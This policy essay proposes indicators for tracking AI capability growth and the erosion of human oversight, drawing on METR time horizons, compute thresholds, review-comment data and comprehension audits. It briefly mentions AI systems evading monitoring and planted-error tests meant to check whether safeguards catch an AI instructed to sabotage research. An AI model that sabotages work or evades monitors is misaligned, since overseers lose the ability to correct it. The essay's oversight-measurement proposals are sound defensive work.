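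*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) gives the doubling time of about 3.6 months and reports that public models reach up to 27 hours. METR's original data, covering 2019 to 2025, showed a doubling roughly every seven months.

By definition, a model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of all 27-hour tasks, so the figure does not mean that it can safely work alone for that long. If k is 1, the same model succeeds 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about seven hours. An official deciding how much checking to require should look at a success rate higher than 50 per cent.

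The full title of the November update adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Part of the reason is the time it takes to measure how long people need for the tasks. If two specialists each attempted 50 tasks of 32 hours, the timing alone would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. METR therefore estimates many of the human times. In a January revision of the test, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the test's 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The range of uncertainty was also wide, with an upper end 2.3 times the central estimate for the model Claude Opus 4.5. METR also found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks the test includes.

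The test also favours work that a computer can mark. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and models are therefore easy to train. METR has added tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The newest models were nevertheless "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

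The time horizon is therefore a good early signal about one kind of work, software. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce, but a test of software tasks can't support that conclusion. A benefits agency would need separate evidence about how well AI handles benefit claims.

### Tests that stop telling models apart

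Once the best models all score close to 100 per cent on a test, it can't show which is strongest or whether progress has sped up. This can happen quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems try to reproduce published research. They succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had reached the test's ceiling fifteen months later.

When tests become too easy for their models, companies fall back on weaker evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. By then, the model had reached the ceiling on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company based this argument mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

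Researchers can continue a series of measurements by linking old tests to new ones. If several models take both, their results show how much harder the new test is, and a statistician can put all the scores on one scale. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests in this way. Its scale has no natural unit, so a rise of ten points does not correspond to any particular increase in danger. Its method also changes, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a revision that gives better-founded estimates of uncertainty. After a change like this, a public index should publish the old and new versions side by side for a year or two and retest some older models. When METR revised its time horizon measure, it did not re-estimate any of the models from before 2023, so growth rates in the two versions cannot be compared over the whole period.

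### Why training compute ages badly

Legislators have preferred a simpler measure, the number of computing operations a company uses to train a model. Companies know it roughly before training begins, and nobody has to design a test. But it measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do, and developers keep learning to get more capability from fewer operations.

Suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. After t years, a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations takes:

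10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ

After two years this is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. After three it is 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below the European Union's threshold as well as California's.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations, in many cases considerably less. California's threshold of 10²⁶ would miss these models, some of which advanced the frontier. The count includes the later stages of training, according to a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish cited in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

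Measuring only the final training run also misses much of the effort behind a model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies spend heavily on experiments to find better training recipes before they commit to a long run. A large run doesn't guarantee a stronger model either. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not rate it much higher than smaller rivals.

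A compute threshold is still useful as a first filter, because a regulator can apply it before a model exists. Models above the threshold would automatically go to the testers, as would models below it that scored highly on a short set of tests. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is a reason to track each company's total compute as well as its largest training run.

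OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in November 2026: pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training (lower is better). Under his proposal, companies would agree on limits based partly on loss, and would not pass each limit until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected that loss does not capture what a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. The examples below, from Kaplan's data as summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), support the objection.

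| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost identical losses but are 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the OpenAI models but scores well below o3 on the index. Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

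### Measures of oversight

There is no agreed measure of the erosion of oversight. A useful starting point is the "oversight gap", which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. The gap can widen even if staff work as hard as before, because AI produces more for them to check or makes more consequential decisions. The paper proposes 14 measures for AI companies, several of which would suit a public agency.

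One of the easiest measures to keep is a list of what AI systems may do without human approval. Each addition may look reasonable, but an auditor who kept every year's version could compare the latest with the first. Chan and colleagues also suggest recording how staff divide their time between doing work and reviewing AI's work, and how often faults are discovered only after someone has approved the output.

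*AI's share of research work.* In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures of this kind for the company itself. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reported that the company's AI "leads" 26 per cent of its research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. The company also estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research computing and AI-driven research about 12 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Those estimates cover one week in July, so they will show a trend only if the company repeats them. The 26 per cent figure also does not measure whether the person who approves the work understands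 it.

*Human review of AI output.* *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares how programmers reviewed each other's code in early 2024 and from late 2025 to mid-2026, using public AI projects run by 224 organisations. For code with no detected AI use, the share that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80 per cent. But by June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46 per cent of its early 2024 level for this code, and to 36 per cent for code with signs of AI use.

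An indicator that counted only whether a review took place would have shown almost no change. The drop in review comments suggests, but does not prove, that people are reading less closely. Cleaner code needs fewer comments, and comments also fell on code with no detected AI use, though AI may have written some of that code without leaving a trace. Inside Anthropic, human review has become the bottleneck as AI writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Managers feel the most pressure to reduce checking when it is the bottleneck.

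*Ability to work without AI.* Bodkin and colleagues propose a more direct test, a "comprehension audit" that resembles an oral examination. An auditor picks a piece of AI-assisted research and questions the people responsible, who may not use AI to answer. If they cannot explain it, the company must pause any release that depends on it until they can. The number of audits needs not be large. If a share f of all projects would fail, n random audits find at least one failure with probability:

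1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random gives a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits, so auditors looking for the first signs of decline would also have to follow up suspicious cases. Nobody has yet tried this auditing scheme in an AI company. A benefits agency could run a simpler version by having randomly chosen caseworkers decide a sample of old claims without the AI system.

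*Incident reporting.* The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Incident counts are also hard to interpret, because a rise may mean that systems have become more dangerous or that staff have become more willing to report. The time between a fault and its discovery is a better measure of oversight, because it lengthens when fewer people are looking.

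### A small panel of measures

A government could start with five measures. More would give officials a wider choice of figures to quote selectively.

| Measure | Likely source | How somebody could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, alongside a broader capability index | A public testing institute | Train models on similar tasks, or withhold the strongest model |
| Share of AI companies' research that AI leads | Company records, checked by outside evaluators | Relabel AI-led work as collaboration |
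| Share of planted errors that human reviewers catch | An auditor | Warn reviewers that a test is coming |
| Accuracy of staff working without AI | A public audit office | Coach staff beforehand, or send only the best |
| Incidents and near misses, with time to discovery | A regulator | Define incidents narrowly, or discourage reports |

The planted errors are adapted from a proposal by Chan and colleagues to test whether a company's safeguards catch an AI system instructed to sabotage research. In a benefits agency, the auditor could insert mistakes into a few draft decisions, see whether caseworkers correct them, and then withdraw the drafts before any claimant receives one. The results are harder to fake than a record of time spent on each file, since a caseworker can leave a file open without reading it.

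The first two measures track how capabilities accumulate and how fast AI may be adding to them. The other three concern people and could worsen in an agency that had used the same model for years.

### Why the same institutions must be observed repeatedly

A survey that chose different agencies each year could give a misleading picture of all three. Suppose ten agencies use AI, and their staff decide 80 per cent of test claims correctly without it. Three years later, their score has fallen to 60 per cent. Ten more agencies have just adopted AI, and staff there still score 90. The average for all twenty is 75, so the survey would show a fall of 5 points even though the score at the first ten agencies fell by 20.

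Changes in which projects are counted can also exaggerate a decline. Bodkin and colleagues separately examined accounts that submit very large amounts of code, often through automation. In early 2024, people reviewed about half of these accounts' submissions. The share reviewed later fell below 30 per cent across all projects, but in a fixed group of active projects the typical quarterly figure was 40 per cent.

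Repeating a test also separates a slow trend from chance. If an audit office tests an agency's staff on 200 claims and they get 80 per cent right, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points either way. A decline of 3 points a year would be too small to detect from one yearly test to the next, but a 15-point drop over five years would be clear.

Li and colleagues, whose idea of trajectory neglect concerns this kind of blind spot, add that even repeated observations can't show that AI is to blame without a suitable comparison. For comparison, auditors could follow a few similar offices that adopt AI later or not at all. But they should choose the staff to test at random on each visit, because caseworkers who took the test every year would get better at it.

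### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it to control behaviour. This is now known as Goodhart's law. It creates a conflict among the four tests of a good indicator, because tying a figure to a decision gives people a reason to distort it.

Companies could all respect a limit on pretraining loss while the risk it was meant to contain grew. Kaplan warns that a company could shift its loss figure by changing its mix of training data or the format of the evaluation. A limit would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't capture and which may be more dangerous.

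Leaving indicators without consequences would avoid this, but Social Security's long record suggests that they can then be ignored for years. A better compromise is for a bad figure to trigger an inspection instead of a penalty. If a benefits agency's unaided accuracy fell below a set level, the audit office would carry out a full inspection, and the minister would have to respond to the findings. An agency would then gain less by coaching its staff to score well, since inspectors could visit even if its figure was good. Bodkin and colleagues similarly propose that individuals' audit results must not affect their performance reviews.

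The publisher can also make measures harder to distort by keeping this year's tasks private while revealing the method and last year's tasks. Using several measures helps too, because it is harder to distort them all at once. If reviewers catch a larger share of planted errors while real faults take longer to discover, somebody has probably learned to recognise the planted ones.

### Who holds the data, and who should publish it

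Anyone can recalculate much of the Social Security projection from published data. AI companies, however, control most of the evidence about their own research, and the public sees only the models they release. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's data, points out that the data included three models from August, September and November that Anthropic had not released. The November model scored well above the company's best public one. An index based only on public models would therefore lag behind companies' internal models by an unknown amount.

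Evaluators who are given access to a company's evidence may not be able to publish it. In autumn 2026 METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its main finding was that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate concern. METR could still state its overall conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

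National statistics offices already handle a similar problem by collecting confidential figures from businesses and publishing totals. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for AI companies, possibly with industry-wide totals. But with so few leading companies, a total could hide a collapse in oversight at one company if oversight at its rivals held steady. The publisher would therefore need permission to name a company that crossed a set threshold.

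No single body is well placed to produce all five measures. A public testing institute has the technical skill to measure capabilities, an audit office has experience inspecting reluctant agencies, and a regulator can require incident reports. One of these bodies should publish all five measures together on a date fixed by law, and its chief statistician should have the same protection from dismissal as Social Security's chief actuary. If a company or agency fails to supply a figure, the publisher should leave the space blank and print the organization's name beside it.
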